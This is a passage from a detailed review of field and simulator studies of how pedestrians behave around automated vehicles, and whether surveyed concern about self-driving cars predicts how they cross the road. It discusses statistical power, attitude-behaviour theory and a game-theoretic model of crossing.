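| Razmi Rad and colleagues | Trust in automated vehicles | Before the first crossing | Pressing a key to move a figure on a screen | More crossing, but only in the models without a baseline for each person |
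| Kaleefathullah and colleagues | Trust and perceived risk | After each of 50 crossings | Walking in a simulator | 35% stepped out when the display first failed; trust then fell and perceived risk rose |

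## What people do around real vehicles on real streets

Pedestrians on real streets face actual danger, unlike those in a simulator, but researchers can't choose the gaps in the traffic and often know nothing about the people they are watching. That makes it hard to connect what someone thinks of self-driving cars with how they cross.

### The Greenwich shuttle trial

For about a month in the winter of 2018, four driverless electric pods carried passengers along the Thames Path on London's Greenwich Peninsula, among people walking, jogging and cycling. Each pod was 3.7 metres long and travelled at about 15 km/h (9 mph). It held up to three passengers and a steward who could take over, but reflective windows hid their faces from people outside. Each pod had the word "driverless" on its bodywork.

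Two publications from the University of Greenwich cover the trial. The project report is by Hulse, Xie and Galea (2018), in *Perceptions of, and behaviours around, driverless vehicles*. A later journal paper by Hulse (2022), in *Pedestrians’ perceived vulnerability and observed behaviours relating to crossing and passing interactions*, reanalyses the same observations and adds a local survey. Between them they draw on four groups of people:

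| Group | When | People | What the researchers recorded |
|---|---|---|---|
| National survey | 2016 | 916 | Risk ratings and general attitude |
| Greenwich survey | Before the trial | 267 | Risk ratings |
| Trial survey | During and just after the trial | 65, including 7 pedestrians | Risk rating of the pods and general attitude |
| Observation | During the trial | 330 (66 crossing, 264 passing) | Behaviour near the pods |

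The researchers observed passers-by whom they had neither recruited nor identified. A few may also have filled in a questionnaire, but nobody could match their answers to their behaviour. We can therefore compare the answers of one group with the behaviour of another, but we can't tell whether someone who thought the pods were dangerous crossed more carefully.

In surveys before the trial, the national sample rated walking near self-driving cars as slightly less risky than walking near human-driven ones, but the ratings from 267 people who lived or worked in Greenwich did not differ significantly (p = 0.541). Local people may have thought differently, but the smaller survey was also less likely to detect a small effect. If the true difference had been as large as in the national survey, a sample of 267 would have missed it about three times in ten.

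In the trial survey, 84% of people who had encountered the pods were positive about self-driving vehicles on public roads, at least under certain conditions, compared with 43% in the national survey. Hulse and colleagues suggest that seeing or riding in a pod may have removed some concerns. But 57 of the 65 respondents had been passengers, and 55% of all respondents said they had been positive beforehand and still were. Only seven answered as pedestrians. They rated the pods' risk at 2.71 out of 7 on average, compared with 1.65 among passengers, but seven people are too few to draw conclusions from the difference.

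The worries people mentioned during the trial also had little to do with being hit. Before the trial, those who accepted the vehicles conditionally mostly wanted thorough safety testing, but during it they more often worried that the vehicles would take space from pedestrians and cyclists. One complained that a pod had blocked the whole cycle lane. That worry is a good reason to oppose the pods, but it gives people little reason to wait longer before crossing in front of one.

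### How people crossed in front of the pods

Two researchers in inconspicuous clothes watched a junction where people often crossed the pods' lane, which was 3.3 metres wide. The spot had no signals or crossing markings. The researchers filled in a checklist for each person who arrived as a pod was approaching.

| Choice | People | Pod within 10 m when they set off | Inattentive | Hesitated | Sped up | Slowed down |
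|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Crossed in front | 32 | 53% | 22% | 9% | 19% | 9% |
| Crossed behind | 27 | 96% | 15% | 19% | 0% | 30% |
| Waited for the pod to pass | 7 | Not applicable | 0% | 29% | 0% | 29% |

The researchers treated any distance of 10 metres or less as unsafe. A pod covers 10 metres in 2.4 seconds, and an average adult needs about 2.6 seconds to cross the lane. Someone who set off with the pod 10 metres away would still be in the lane when it arrived, unless they hurried or the pod slowed down.

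Hulse reports that 74% of people accepted an unsafe gap, but this figure makes the crossings look more dangerous than they were because it includes people who walked behind the pod. People crossing behind it naturally set off when it is close, and only those who crossed in front were relying on the gap. Seventeen of the 66 people, about a quarter, crossed in front after setting off with the pod within 10 metres. Nobody was hit. The researchers didn't systematically record what the pods did, so it is unclear how often a pod had to brake.

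The two publications draw nearly opposite conclusions from these 66 crossings. In the project report, Hulse and colleagues had predicted that people would tend to cross in front of the pods because they expected the pods to yield. They write that the observations supported this and that people "were commonly taking more risks". In the later paper, Hulse concludes that people did not take more risks. That paper tests Millard-Ball's 2018 prediction that people would feel less vulnerable near self-driving vehicles and so behave more boldly. Hulse notes that many people who stepped out went behind the pod, and that some of those who went in front sped up, which suggests that they were paying attention and felt some unease.

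Neither conclusion is secure, because the researchers did not watch people cross in front of human-driven vehicles at the same junction. Hulse compares the 89% of people who did not wait in Greenwich with the 60% to 65% who did not wait at unmarked crossing points in earlier studies of ordinary traffic. But the pods were slow and there were only four of them, so stepping out was easier than on a busy road, whether or not a person was driving. The project report recommends a direct comparison as the next step.

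The best clue to whether risk ratings predict behaviour comes from comparing men and women. Women in both surveys rated the risk of walking near self-driving cars higher than men did. At the junction, 7 of 21 women crossed in front of the pod, compared with 25 of 45 men. Hulse found no significant link between gender and crossing choice, and writes that the observations did not support the difference in the survey. But the sample was small, and the 95% confidence interval for the gap (men minus women) runs from about −3 to 47 percentage points. Women's greater sense of risk may have made them much more careful or made no difference. Even a clear gap would not show that concern about self-driving cars affected how people crossed, since men might also be more willing to cross in front of an ordinary van.

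### How people shared the path

The researchers watched another 264 people meet a pod on a narrow stretch of the path. Before the trial, 54% of people there had walked in the middle or spread out across the path. When a pod came towards them, 95% kept to one side or moved over. When one came from behind, 73% did. The researchers think many of the others hadn't noticed the quiet electric vehicle. People in groups were less likely to make way than people on their own.

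Hulse interprets people moving aside, mostly towards the open riverside and away from a construction fence, as a sign of discomfort. That is plausible, but the lack of space is a simpler explanation. The zone was about 3.5 metres wide and a pod was 1.7 metres wide, which left at most 1.8 metres for everybody else, so anyone in the middle had to move however they felt about self-driving vehicles.

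One man noticed a pod behind him and deliberately stayed in its way, then shouted and gestured at it before letting it pass. Another pressed his face against a pod's door, which made it stop, and stared inside, apparently delighted. The researchers could only guess from this behavior what either man thought of self-driving vehicles.

### Twenty minutes among robotaxis in Guangzhou

For *The Formation of Trust in Autonomous Vehicles after Interacting with Robotaxis*, Chang, Yi and colleagues (2025) recruited 33 people in Guangzhou who lived near a zebra crossing without traffic lights, in an area where robotaxis carried paying passengers. All but two were under 35. The road was about 15 metres wide and carried buses, trucks and human-driven cars as well as robotaxis.

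Participants filled in the Pedestrian Behaviour Questionnaire before the day of the experiment. At the crossing, they answered questions about their trust in self-driving cars. They then spent 20 minutes crossing back and forth as many times as they safely could. The robotaxi company Pony AI supplied an extra car that drove through repeatedly. The experimenters described it as fully unmanned, although a safety driver sat in the front. The driver never had to intervene. Afterwards, participants answered the trust questions again and completed the Pedestrian Receptivity Questionnaire for the first time.

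Chang and colleagues report that trust rose significantly, but the main effect of time in their model was not significant (p = 0.2). The change in trust depended on people's scores on the receptivity questionnaire's interaction subscale, which covers their confidence about crossing in front of the cars (time-by-score interaction, p = 0.01). Each extra point on that subscale was associated with a trust score 0.69 higher before the crossings and 0.82 higher afterwards.

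These two slopes differ by 0.13, so the interaction coefficient should be 0.13, but the paper's table gives −0.31, with a standard error of 0.34. Those values also don't match the F of 7.26 in the same row. For a single coefficient, F is the squared ratio of the coefficient to its standard error, which here would be (−0.31 / 0.34)², or about 0.8. The other rows pass this check, apart from rounding. A coefficient of 0.13 with a standard error of about 0.05 would produce the reported F, so the most likely explanation is that the coefficient and standard error in that row are misprints and the p-value is correct.

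The main effect of time is also easy to misread. In a model with an interaction, it is the estimated change for someone who scores zero on the subscale, and the lowest possible score is 1. So the p-value of 0.2 doesn't show that average trust stayed the same. If the researchers entered the scores as they were, the model's estimate is:

change in trust = −0.56 + 0.13 × interaction score

This gives a rise in trust of 0.35 for someone who scores 7 and 0.09 for someone who scores 5, but a fall of 0.17 for someone who scores 3. Trust rises only for people who score above about 4.3, so whether it rose on average depends on how many people did. Chang and colleagues don't give the average trust scores before and after. They also had no comparison group that answered the trust questions twice without meeting a robotaxi.

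Chang and colleagues suggest that a good experience strengthened the views of people who were already receptive, but they measured receptivity only after the crossings. A good experience during those 20 minutes could have raised both receptivity and the second trust score. That alone would make receptivity match the second trust score more closely than the first, which is the pattern they found.

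People who said they often made errors on foot trusted the cars more, and they seem to have done so from the start. The researchers suggest the reason is that the cars responded safely to those errors during the experiment. In that case, the link should have been stronger after the crossings than before, but the final model includes no such change.

All of these results are about trust, because the paper analyses only the questionnaires, although a drone hovering at 50 metres also filmed everyone's movements. The footage could help show whether concern predicts crossing behaviour, since participants gave their first trust score before any crossing. Researchers could test whether trusting people accepted shorter gaps from the robotaxis than from human-driven cars on the same road. With 33 people, a correlation would have to be at least 0.34 to reach significance. The instruction to cross as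 often as possible may also have hidden some caution, because it gave worried people a reason to hurry.

### Cars with a hidden driver

Some researchers without a self-driving car made an ordinary one look driverless. This is called a Wizard of Oz experiment because a hidden person does what a machine appears to do. Researchers can control how the car approaches, and pedestrians can encounter it without signing up for a study.

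In *Ghost Driver*, Rothenbücher, Li and colleagues (2016) disguised the driver as a car seat so that the car would look driverless. The costume was a wire mesh and papier-mâché shell under a normal seat cover, with see-through fabric around the driver's head. The driver wore black gloves and held the bottom of the steering wheel. The car had fake sensors and stickers reading "Stanford Autonomous Car". Of the 30 people interviewed afterwards, 26 had thought the car was driving itself, although the interviewers told them what the study was about before asking.

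The researchers filmed 67 people on the Stanford University campus. A colleague radioed the driver when someone was approaching, so that the car and the person would reach the crosswalk at the same moment. On the second day, the car came in faster, stopped later and then briefly moved forward just as the person was about to cross. Some people paused or slowed down when it did this, but only two clearly avoided walking in front of it. The share of pedestrians who did so is probably closer to 2 in 49 than 2 in 67, because the other 18 people met the car at a traffic circle that the researchers had chosen for its cyclists.

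That is about 4%, compared with the 41% in Greenwich who walked behind a pod. The Stanford car was leaving a car park across a pavement and had to give way, while the Greenwich junction had no marked priority. Both vehicles looked driverless, so the difference probably reflects who was expected to stop more than what people thought of automation.

Several people at Stanford said they had felt uneasy. One "kept an eye out while crossing" and another "wanted to make sure that it wasn't going to hit me". They still crossed, which fits the idea that worry doesn't necessarily stop people from crossing. But the researchers judged from the footage that the crossing looked normal, and they didn't film the same crosswalk with a visible driver for comparison. Unease could have made someone start half a second later without anyone noticing.

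In *Interaction between pedestrians and automated vehicles* (2018), Rodríguez Palmeiro, van der Kint and colleagues measured the shortest gap pedestrians would accept in front of a supposedly automated car. They varied the car's appearance, for example by adding a "self-driving" sign or having the person in the driver's seat read a newspaper. In interviews, people said they had taken the signs and the newspaper into account, but the car's appearance did not significantly affect that gap. People may have overestimated how much these things influenced them, or the influence may have been too small for the experiment to detect.

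In two Swedish experiments, reported in *Communicating Intent of Automated Vehicles to Pedestrians* (2018), Habibovic, Malmsten Lundgren and colleagues used a right-hand-drive Volvo with its real steering wheel hidden and a dummy wheel on the left. The person at the dummy wheel looked at pedestrians when the car was supposedly under human control and read a newspaper when it was supposedly driving itself. None of the 33 participants suspected the trick.

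In the first experiment, nine people stood at the kerb and said whether they would start crossing before the car stopped. One said yes, and three did when a strip of light above the windscreen showed what the car was about to do. They never crossed, so their answers report only what they intended to do.

In the second experiment, 24 people walked across a lane in a parking garage to a ticket machine and rated how safe they felt, from 1 to 5. As the car approached, the median rating was 5 with an attentive driver, 3 when the car seemed to be driving itself, and 5 when it also had the light strip. Habibovic and colleagues compared the ratings with a test meant for separate groups, although the same people had rated every condition, but a two-point drop on this scale is still large.

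The newspaper may explain more of the fall than automation does. One participant said, "I looked at the driver but it did not help." A driver who ignores you is alarming in any car, but a robotaxi with nobody in the front seat doesn't give the impression that a driver is ignoring you. The researchers analysed how safe people felt but not when they stepped out, so their results can't show whether those who felt unsafe waited longer. One participant did say they had waited until they were sure the car had completely stopped.

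Later experiments filmed more people. *On-Road and Online Studies to Investigate Beliefs and Behaviors* (2020) describes a hidden-driver experiment with 130 people in the Netherlands. Groups looked at the car for longer than people on their own did, but the reverse was true with a normal car. Looking for longer could be a sign of worry, but people in a group may also have been pointing out the strange car to each other.

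In *On face value*, Large, Harvey and colleagues (2025) filmed 520 people in Britain near a car with a hidden driver and collected 64 survey responses. The car had either no display or one of three, including a human face. People looked at the face more often and for longer, and liked it most. They rated both the face and a simpler car symbol well for clarity and trust. Yet many people said they still relied on the car's movement to decide when to cross. If so, their general opinion of self-driving cars may matter much less once they can see the car slowing down.

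### Footage of robotaxis without attitude scores

Robotaxi services make the disguises less necessary, because researchers can film thousands of encounters between pedestrians and cars that drive themselves. With a camera above a crossing, they can measure waiting times, accepted gaps and safety margins. If human-driven cars use the same crossing, researchers can compare the two with the same traffic rules and road width, which the Greenwich trial could not do.

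Early street studies of self-driving vehicles had mixed results. Hulse reports that Madigan and colleagues (2019) analysed video from shuttle trials in France and Greece and found no evidence that pedestrians and cyclists changed course or stopped to let the vehicles go first. In a small German study from the same year, Löcken and colleagues saw some people step onto the grass as a vehicle passed, while others refused to move. Three inattentive pedestrians crossed less than 10 metres in front of it. Large and colleagues mention other field studies in which people played with the car to test its sensors. Someone who jumps in front of a robotaxi for fun probably trusts it to stop, but might also be hostile to it or showing off to friends.

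Even very good footage would not show whether concern predicts crossing. Suppose that half the people on each of two streets are worried about self-driving cars and half are relaxed. Everyone accepts a 5-second gap in front of human-driven cars. In front of robotaxis, they accept these gaps:

| Street | Worried people | Relaxed people | Average |
|---|---|---|---|
| First street | 6.0 seconds | 4.0 seconds | 5.0 seconds |
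| Second street | 5.5 seconds | 5.5 seconds | 5.5 seconds |

On one hypothetical street, concern changes the gap in traffic that pedestrians accept by two seconds, but the average gap is the same as for human-driven cars. On a second street, concern makes no difference, but the average gap is half a second longer than for human-driven cars. A researcher with only the averages could easily get this backwards and conclude that concern matters only on the second street. Gaps would vary more from person to person on the first street, but that wouldn't show that concern was the cause, because they would also vary more if some people were in a hurry and others weren't.

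The cars' behaviour can also change the safety margin, because a robotaxi that brakes early widens it even if the pedestrian does nothing differently. In the Guangzhou experiment, the self-driving cars always slowed or stopped safely. After a few months near such cars, people may step out sooner because they have learned how the cars drive, but still tell pollsters that the technology worries them.

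Cameras also miss people who avoid the street being filmed. If the most worried people walk down another street or use a crossing with traffic lights, the people in the footage will be less worried, on average, than the neighbourhood as a whole. The footage could then show people crossing normally even though concern had led others to cross elsewhere.

Researchers could measure attitudes by interviewing pedestrians in the street, but asking before they cross may make them think about the danger, and asking afterwards may produce answers that reflect how the crossing went. It would be better to survey residents some weeks earlier, then film those who agree as they walk a route used by both robotaxis and human-driven cars. Comparing the gaps each person accepts for the two kinds of car would remove most of the effect of being generally bold or cautious. To have an 80% chance of detecting a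 correlation of 0.2 between concern and the difference in gaps, researchers would need about 194 people, nearly six times as many as crossed the road in the Guangzhou study.

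## Why stated concern might fail to predict crossing

Until researchers run such a study, the case that concern predicts crossing rests mostly on an argument. Suppose Nadia tells a pollster in March that self-driving cars worry her a lot, and in June she is standing at the kerb as a robotaxi approaches. We should expect her to hold out for a longer gap than a relaxed person would if five premises are true:

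1. Her answer reflected a lasting view, which she still holds in June.
2. She notices that the car is driving itself.
3. Her view makes this particular gap look more dangerous to her.
4. That extra danger outweighs the car's speed and distance, her hurry and what other people at the kerb are doing.
5. Her extra caution shows up in whatever the researchers measure.

Each premise is plausible, but the argument works only if all five are true. If each held for 80% of the people for whom the earlier ones held, all five would hold for about a third of worried people (0.8⁵ = 0.33). If worry increased the average gap accepted by that third by one second and didn't affect the rest, the average for all worried people would increase by only about a third of a second.

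Concern about self-driving cars could also predict how people cross without influencing it. An anxious person might tell a pollster that self-driving cars worry them and also wait longer for every vehicle, buses included. The poll answer would still be useful for forecasting, though general anxiety would explain both the answer and the waiting.

### Whether the answer reflects a lasting view

Many people have never encountered a self-driving car and may form a survey answer on the spot from the last news story they saw. Results have swung by more than ten points between AAA's polls, which is hard to explain if nearly everyone has a settled view.

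If a person's attitude changes before they cross, their earlier attitude is a poor guide to how they will cross. Davidson and Jaccard (1979), in *Variables that moderate the attitude-behavior relation*, followed 244 women for two years and found that attitudes predicted behaviour less well when more time passed between the two. Stability also matters for intentions. Conner and Norman (2025), in *Attitudes, intentions and behavior change*, describe a study in which stable intentions correlated with later behaviour at 0.60 and unstable ones at 0.27.

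Stated concern predicts crossing less well if it changes between the survey and the crossing. Suppose people's concern in June correlates at 0.4 with the gaps in traffic they accept in June, and at 0.5 with their concern in March. If only current concern affects crossing, concern in March will correlate with the June gaps at 0.5 × 0.4 = 0.2.

Some people do have lasting views, though, and pollsters could try to identify them. In a study of COVID-19 precautions, Conner and colleagues tested eight features of attitudes, including certainty and knowledge. After they allowed for how stable each attitude was, only its importance to the person still affected how well it predicted behaviour. Pollsters could therefore ask people how much the subject matters to them as well as how worried they are. Someone who crosses in front of robotaxis on the way to work has probably thought about them more than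 someone who lives far from any.

### Whether people notice that the car is self-driving

Pedestrians may watch how a car moves without checking who is driving it. Hulse quotes Dey and Terken (2017), who concluded that pedestrians "appear to consider the car as an entity" and don't distinguish it from its driver. In studies of ordinary traffic, only 3% to 4% of pedestrians gestured or spoke to a driver. Nobody crossing in Greenwich tried to communicate with a pod.

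Pedestrians may also be unable to tell which cars are self-driving. Adam Millard-Ball, an environmental studies professor at the University of California, Santa Cruz, expects this because he thinks self-driving cars will arrive gradually and mix with ordinary ones, according to The Drive's *Pedestrians could bully self driving cars into traffic jam hell*. If worried people wait for a gap one second longer only when they recognise a self-driving car, and they recognise one in four, their average gap in front of these cars will be only a quarter of a second longer.

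The objection that pedestrians may not recognise a self-driving car is weaker where robotaxis are common. The cars have conspicuous sensors, and residents who see them every day learn what they look like. People in the Luxembourg focus groups also said they check what the driver is doing, so they would probably notice an empty seat. But recognition is much harder at dusk, in rain or through a reflective windscreen. Experimenters usually tell participants which vehicles drive themselves, so an experiment may find a stronger effect of concern than there would be on a real street.

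### Whether general worry changes how one gap looks

Ajzen and Fishbein (1977), in *Attitude-Behavior Relations*, describe attitudes and behaviour by four elements: the target, the action, the context and the time. They reviewed earlier research and found strong links only where the attitude and the behaviour matched closely on at least the target and the action. Psychologists now call this the compatibility principle. Most poll questions about self-driving cars do badly by this standard:

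| Question | Target | Action | Context | Time |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| How worried are you about self-driving cars? | The cars in general | None | None | None |
| Would you be afraid to ride in a self-driving car? | A self-driving car | Riding | None | None |
| How worried would you be about stepping out in front of an empty robotaxi on your street this week? | An empty robotaxi | Crossing | Your street | This week |

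Davidson and Jaccard's study shows how much a question's wording can affect whether the answers predict behaviour. As Macmillan's *Predicting Behavior* summarises it, women's attitudes to birth control in general were unrelated to whether they used the Pill, but their attitudes to taking the Pill were related to it. Even a reliable scale may not predict behaviour. Armitage and Christian describe a 1937 study in which Corey used an established, reliable attitude scale and found a correlation of only 0.02 with behaviour.

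A general attitude predicts a general pattern of behaviour better than it predicts a single action. *Increasing Attitude-Behavior Correspondence by Broadening the Scope of the Behavioral Measure* reports a field experiment that measured the environmental attitudes of 44 residents of a town, then offered them various chances to act for the environment over eight months. The attitude score correlated with single actions at only 0.29 on average, but it predicted a combined index of all the actions better. By the same logic, general concern about self-driving cars might predict a combination of crossing, route choice, riding and voting better than it predicts one crossing.

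There is reason not to rely too heavily on the compatibility principle. In *A Meta-Analysis of the Theory of Reasoned Action*, Schulze and Wittmann (2003) reanalysed 27 studies and found that compatibility made a consistent but rather small difference. The theory requires compatible questions, so most of the studies probably already used fairly compatible ones, which would leave little difference to find.

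Worry may also predict behaviour better than other general attitudes because it is a feeling. Conner and Norman report that attitudes based on how an action feels (for example, whether it is pleasant) correlate with behaviour at 0.30, compared with 0.19 for attitudes based on whether it is useful or harmful. But those feelings are about an action, whereas pollsters usually ask how people feel about a kind of car.

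The Vancouver video experiment tested this premise most directly. People's stated attitudes to self-driving cars were only weakly related to how much the "self-driving" label changed their judgement of a crossing.

### Whether the danger outweighs everything else

A pedestrian at the kerb can see how far away the car is and how fast it is approaching. Hulse reports that in the 2019 Delft experiment by Nuñez Velasco and colleagues, the size of the gap, the vehicle's speed and the type of crossing predicted whether people crossed, but whether the vehicle was automated did not. When vehicles were 4 seconds away, more people crossed in front of the faster one, which was 22 metres away, than the slower one, which was 11 metres away, so people seem to have judged by distance. Ye and colleagues summarise a similar result from the Chinese survey by Feng and colleagues, in which people were more inclined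 to wait when the vehicle was faster or closer.

Hurry and habit can also keep people from doing what they intend, a mismatch psychologists call the intention–behaviour gap. Conner and Norman combine the results of several hundred studies, mostly of health behaviour. On average, attitudes correlate with intentions at 0.51, intentions with behaviour at 0.42, and attitudes with behaviour at 0.30. The last figure means that attitudes account for 9% of the variation in what people do.

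Experiments give better evidence of cause and effect. Their results are usually given as *d*, the difference between two groups' averages in standard deviations. Webb and Sheeran's *Does changing behavioral intentions engender behavior change?* (2006) combines 47 experiments in which one group's intentions became significantly stronger than another's. The average difference was 0.66 in intentions but only 0.36 in behaviour. Even 0.36 may exaggerate the role of intentions. Conner and Norman point out that another 15 experiments hardly changed intentions (0.07) but still changed behaviour by 0.20, so some of the effect must have come about in other ways.

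Sheeran, Harris and Epton's *Does heightening risk appraisals change people's intentions and behavior?* (2014) is more directly about concern, because it covers experiments that made people feel more at risk or more worried about a risk. The average effect was 0.31 standard deviations on intentions and 0.23 on behaviour. If accepted gaps have a standard deviation of 1.5 seconds, as in the earlier illustration, an effect of 0.23 would lengthen them by about a third of a second.

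The effect on behaviour rose to 0.45 when the experimenters also convinced people that a precaution worked and that they could carry it out. This gives the premise some support, because waiting for the next gap obviously works and almost anyone can do it. But the effect was also larger when the precaution was less burdensome, and waiting is a heavy burden for someone about to miss a train.

The premise is also stricter than it needs to be. Worry doesn't have to outweigh speed and distance in general. It only has to tip the balance when the decision is close. Suppose concern replaces trust in the earlier invented model of crossing, and each standard deviation takes 0.4 off the score instead of adding it:

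| Gap | Chance of crossing, average concern | Chance of crossing, concern one standard deviation higher |
|---|---|---|
| 2 seconds | 8% | 6% |
| 5 seconds | 50% | 40% |
| 9 seconds | 96% | 94% |

Concern has the same weight in every row, but it makes much difference only at the 5-second gap. On a street where most gaps are clearly either too short or long enough to cross, researchers could film for weeks and see almost no effect of concern.

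### Whether the caution shows up in the measurements

Besides choosing a different street, a worried person may walk less or take the bus, and studies of accepted gaps miss this too. Rod, King and Oviedo-Trespalacios (2023), in *The impact of perceived injury risk and psychosocial factors on walking equity*, argue that fear of injury can stop people from walking, especially older people. They cite Kummeneje and Rundmo (2019), who found a moderate link between worry as a pedestrian and walking less often. That research is about ordinary traffic, but a person afraid of robotaxis could react the same way.

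A study of a shared street in Ashford, England, shows how the choice of measure can matter. Hulse reports that Moody and Melia (2014) filmed pedestrians and interviewed people there. Of those interviewed, 80% said they felt safer when the space was not shared with vehicles, and the footage showed pedestrians detouring around the edge instead of following the natural line across. The detours fit what people said, but researchers who timed only the gaps between cars would have missed them. Moody and Melia compared only group results, so the study doesn't show whether the most uneasy people took the longest detours.

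People's reports about their own crossing can also be wrong. Participants in the Dutch hidden-driver experiment may have overestimated how much the car's appearance influenced them. If people misjudge what has just influenced them, they may also misjudge how a worry will affect their crossing later.

Researchers can answer much of this objection by recording more of what pedestrians do, including their route, glances at the car, hesitation and whether they cross at all. They would need to decide in advance how to combine these measures, to limit chance findings.

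### Noise and small samples

Even if all five premises hold, random error in the measurements can hide the result. The observed correlation between two measures is:

observed correlation = true correlation × √(reliability of one × reliability of the other)

If concern truly correlates with caution at 0.4, and the survey question and the crossing measure each have a reliability of 0.5, the observed correlation will be 0.4 × √(0.5 × 0.5) = 0.2. Statisticians call this reduction attenuation.

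A single crossing is a particularly noisy measure of how cautious someone is, because so much depends on the traffic at that moment. Averaging several crossings makes the measure more reliable, just as adding statements to a questionnaire does. If one crossing has a reliability of 0.3, the average of eight has a reliability of 0.77 (8 × 0.3 / (1 + 7 × 0.3)). If the concern question has a reliability of 0.6 and the true correlation between concern and caution is 0.4, the observed correlation would be 0.17 with one crossing per person and 0.27 with eight.

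Small correlations require large samples. To have an 80% chance of finding a true correlation *r* significant at the 5% level, researchers need about this many people:

*n* = (2.80 / *z*)² + 3, where *z* = ½ ln((1 + *r*) / (1 − *r*))

The 2.80 is the sum of 1.96, which sets the 5% level, and 0.84, which sets the 80% chance. For a correlation of 0.2, *z* is 0.203 and *n* is 194.

| Correlation the study is looking for | People needed for an 80% chance | Chance of finding it with 33 people |
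|---|---|---|
| 0.1 | 783 | 8% |
| 0.2 | 194 | 20% |
| 0.3 | 85 | 40% |
| 0.4 | 47 | 64% |

The virtual port study and the Guangzhou experiment each had 33 participants. A sample of that size has an 80% chance of detecting a correlation only if the correlation is about 0.47 or higher. The average correlation between attitudes and behaviour is much lower, at 0.30.

A null result from such a study is therefore very weak evidence that there is no link. Suppose someone thinks the correlation is equally likely to be 0.2 or zero. A study of 33 people would find nothing significant 80% of the time if the correlation is 0.2, and 95% of the time if it is zero. After a null result, their probability that there is no link should rise from 50% to 54% (0.95 / (0.95 + 0.80)). If the study had 194 people, it should rise to 83%.

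Small studies can also overstate a correlation. With 33 people, a correlation has to reach 0.34 to be significant. If the true value is 0.2, any significant positive result will exaggerate it by at least 70%, and journals may be more inclined to publish that result than null results from similar studies.

### When confidence makes people bolder

Some researchers expect confident people, who will step out because they are sure the car will stop, to have a more important effect than worried people who wait longer. This would be risk compensation, in which people respond to a safety improvement by taking more risks. Hulse traces the idea to Peltzman, who argued in 1975 that such changes in behaviour can offset the benefits of road safety measures. Wilde later proposed that people have a preferred level of risk and adjust their behaviour to maintain it. Both theories are controversial, especially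 Wilde's.

Millard-Ball applied game theory to the idea in an article published online in 2016 and in print in 2018. *Playing Chicken with Autonomous Vehicles* (Millard-Ball, 2016) summarises the article for general readers. In the game of chicken, two drivers speed towards each other and the one who swerves loses. A pedestrian and a car at a crossing are in a similar position, since each gets through sooner if the other gives way, but both are worse off if they collide.

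The payoffs below are invented and measured in seconds of each side's time. The pedestrian loses 10 seconds by waiting, the car loses 5 by braking, and each loses 10 million, or about four months, in a crash.

| | Car brakes | Car keeps going |
|---|---|---|
| Pedestrian steps out | Pedestrian 0, car −5 | Both −10,000,000 |
| Pedestrian waits | Pedestrian −10, car −5 | Pedestrian −10, car 0 |

The game has two stable outcomes, meaning that neither side would regret its choice. Either the pedestrian steps out and the car brakes, or the pedestrian waits and the car keeps going. With human drivers, pedestrians usually wait, even when they have the right of way, because a driver could be drunk or distracted. A self-driving car that always brakes for people removes that risk. *Game Theoretic Analysis of Road User Safety Scenarios Involving Autonomous Vehicles* (2018) uses a related game in which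 the pedestrian moves first, then the car chooses whether to brake. A pedestrian who knows that the car will brake always does better by stepping out. Millard-Ball imagines city centres in 2050 where pedestrians cross wherever they like and cars can barely move.

The pedestrian's decision depends on how likely they think it is that the car won't stop. If being hit is as bad as waiting 10 million seconds, stepping out to avoid a 10-second wait is worthwhile when that probability is below one in a million.

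| Person | Estimated chance that the car won't stop | Expected cost of stepping out | Choice |
|---|---|---|---|
| Very worried | 1 in 10,000 | 1,000 seconds | Waits |
| Worried | 1 in 100,000 | 100 seconds | Waits |
| Relaxed | 1 in 2 million | 5 seconds | Steps out |
| Very relaxed | 1 in 10 million | 1 second | Steps out |

In this game, risk compensation makes relaxed people bolder and worried people more cautious, so it is a reason to expect concern to predict crossing. But behavior changes only at a threshold of perceived danger. The "very worried" person thinks the danger is ten times greater than the "worried" person does, yet both behave the same way. A questionnaire that separated those two precisely but did not separate "worried" from "relaxed" would not predict crossing.

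The model also requires pedestrians to recognise self-driving cars, and the cars to have enough room to brake. A robotaxi travelling at 30 miles an hour will hit a person who steps out two metres in front of it, even if it is programmed to yield.

The evidence for bolder behaviour is mixed. People in Greenwich gave no clear sign of it around the pods, although Hulse accepts that this may be because local people didn't feel any safer near self-driving vehicles. Hulse also cites Soni and colleagues (2022), who found that positive information about self-driving cars may lead drivers to trust them more and take more risks around them. Pedestrians can become more assertive when a street changes, at least around human drivers. Before a street in New Zealand was redesigned as a shared space, vehicles got priority in 91% of encounters. Afterwards, pedestrians went first slightly more than half the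 time.

A recent experiment at the University of Lincoln, by a different team from the 2022 driving study, tested the game itself. In *Pedestrians play chicken with an autonomous vehicle*, Soni and Fox (2026) had 27 volunteers each cross 20 times in front of a small self-driving vehicle that did not always give way. During a conflict, its software chose randomly between full speed and half speed every half second, using probabilities from a version of the game. The vehicle's top speed was only 0.2 metres a second, and volunteers had to put one foot on each floor tile so that they walked at a similar pace. Pedestrians went first in 57% of conflicts.

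Soni and Fox then estimated how bad a crash would have to be, measured in lost time, to best explain when people gave way. Their estimate was 3 seconds, far too low for a real collision. Participants knew that a passenger in the vehicle held a switch that would stop it. The passenger had to make three emergency stops, and the participants involved all said afterwards that they had been deliberately testing the passenger and would have been less aggressive without that protection. Three people are not much evidence, but their explanation is what risk compensation would predict.

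### When crossing changes the attitude

Crossing can also change how worried people are. If someone steps out in front of a robotaxi every morning and it always stops, their concern will probably fade. In a later survey, the people who cross most boldly would be the least worried, even if worry had no effect on how they crossed. People who avoid the cars would never have those experiences, so their worry could last for years.

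In research on other behaviour, much of the link between attitudes and later actions reflects what people were already doing. Ouellette and Wood (1998), in *Habit and intention in everyday life*, note that psychology students learn early that past behaviour is the best predictor of future behaviour. In Conner and Norman's figures, the correlation between attitudes and behaviour falls from 0.30 to 0.14 when researchers allow for past behaviour, and the correlation between intentions and behaviour falls from 0.42 to 0.22. These adjusted figures may be too low, because researchers usually measure past and future behaviour with the same questions, which makes the two look more alike. Still, if researchers measure concern once and crossing once, even in that order, they could easily mistake the effect of earlier crossings for the effect of concern. Measuring both at the start and again some months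 later would let them test whether each predicts a later change in the other.

Safe crossings can also make people more confident than they should be. After *n* encounters without a failure, the true failure rate could still be as high as about 3/*n*, at the 95% confidence level. Someone who crosses safely in front of robotaxis twice a day, 250 days a year, has 500 encounters after one year, which rules out a failure rate above about 1 in 170. Showing from experience alone that the rate is below the one in a million needed in the game would take that person 3 million safe crossings, or 6,000 years.
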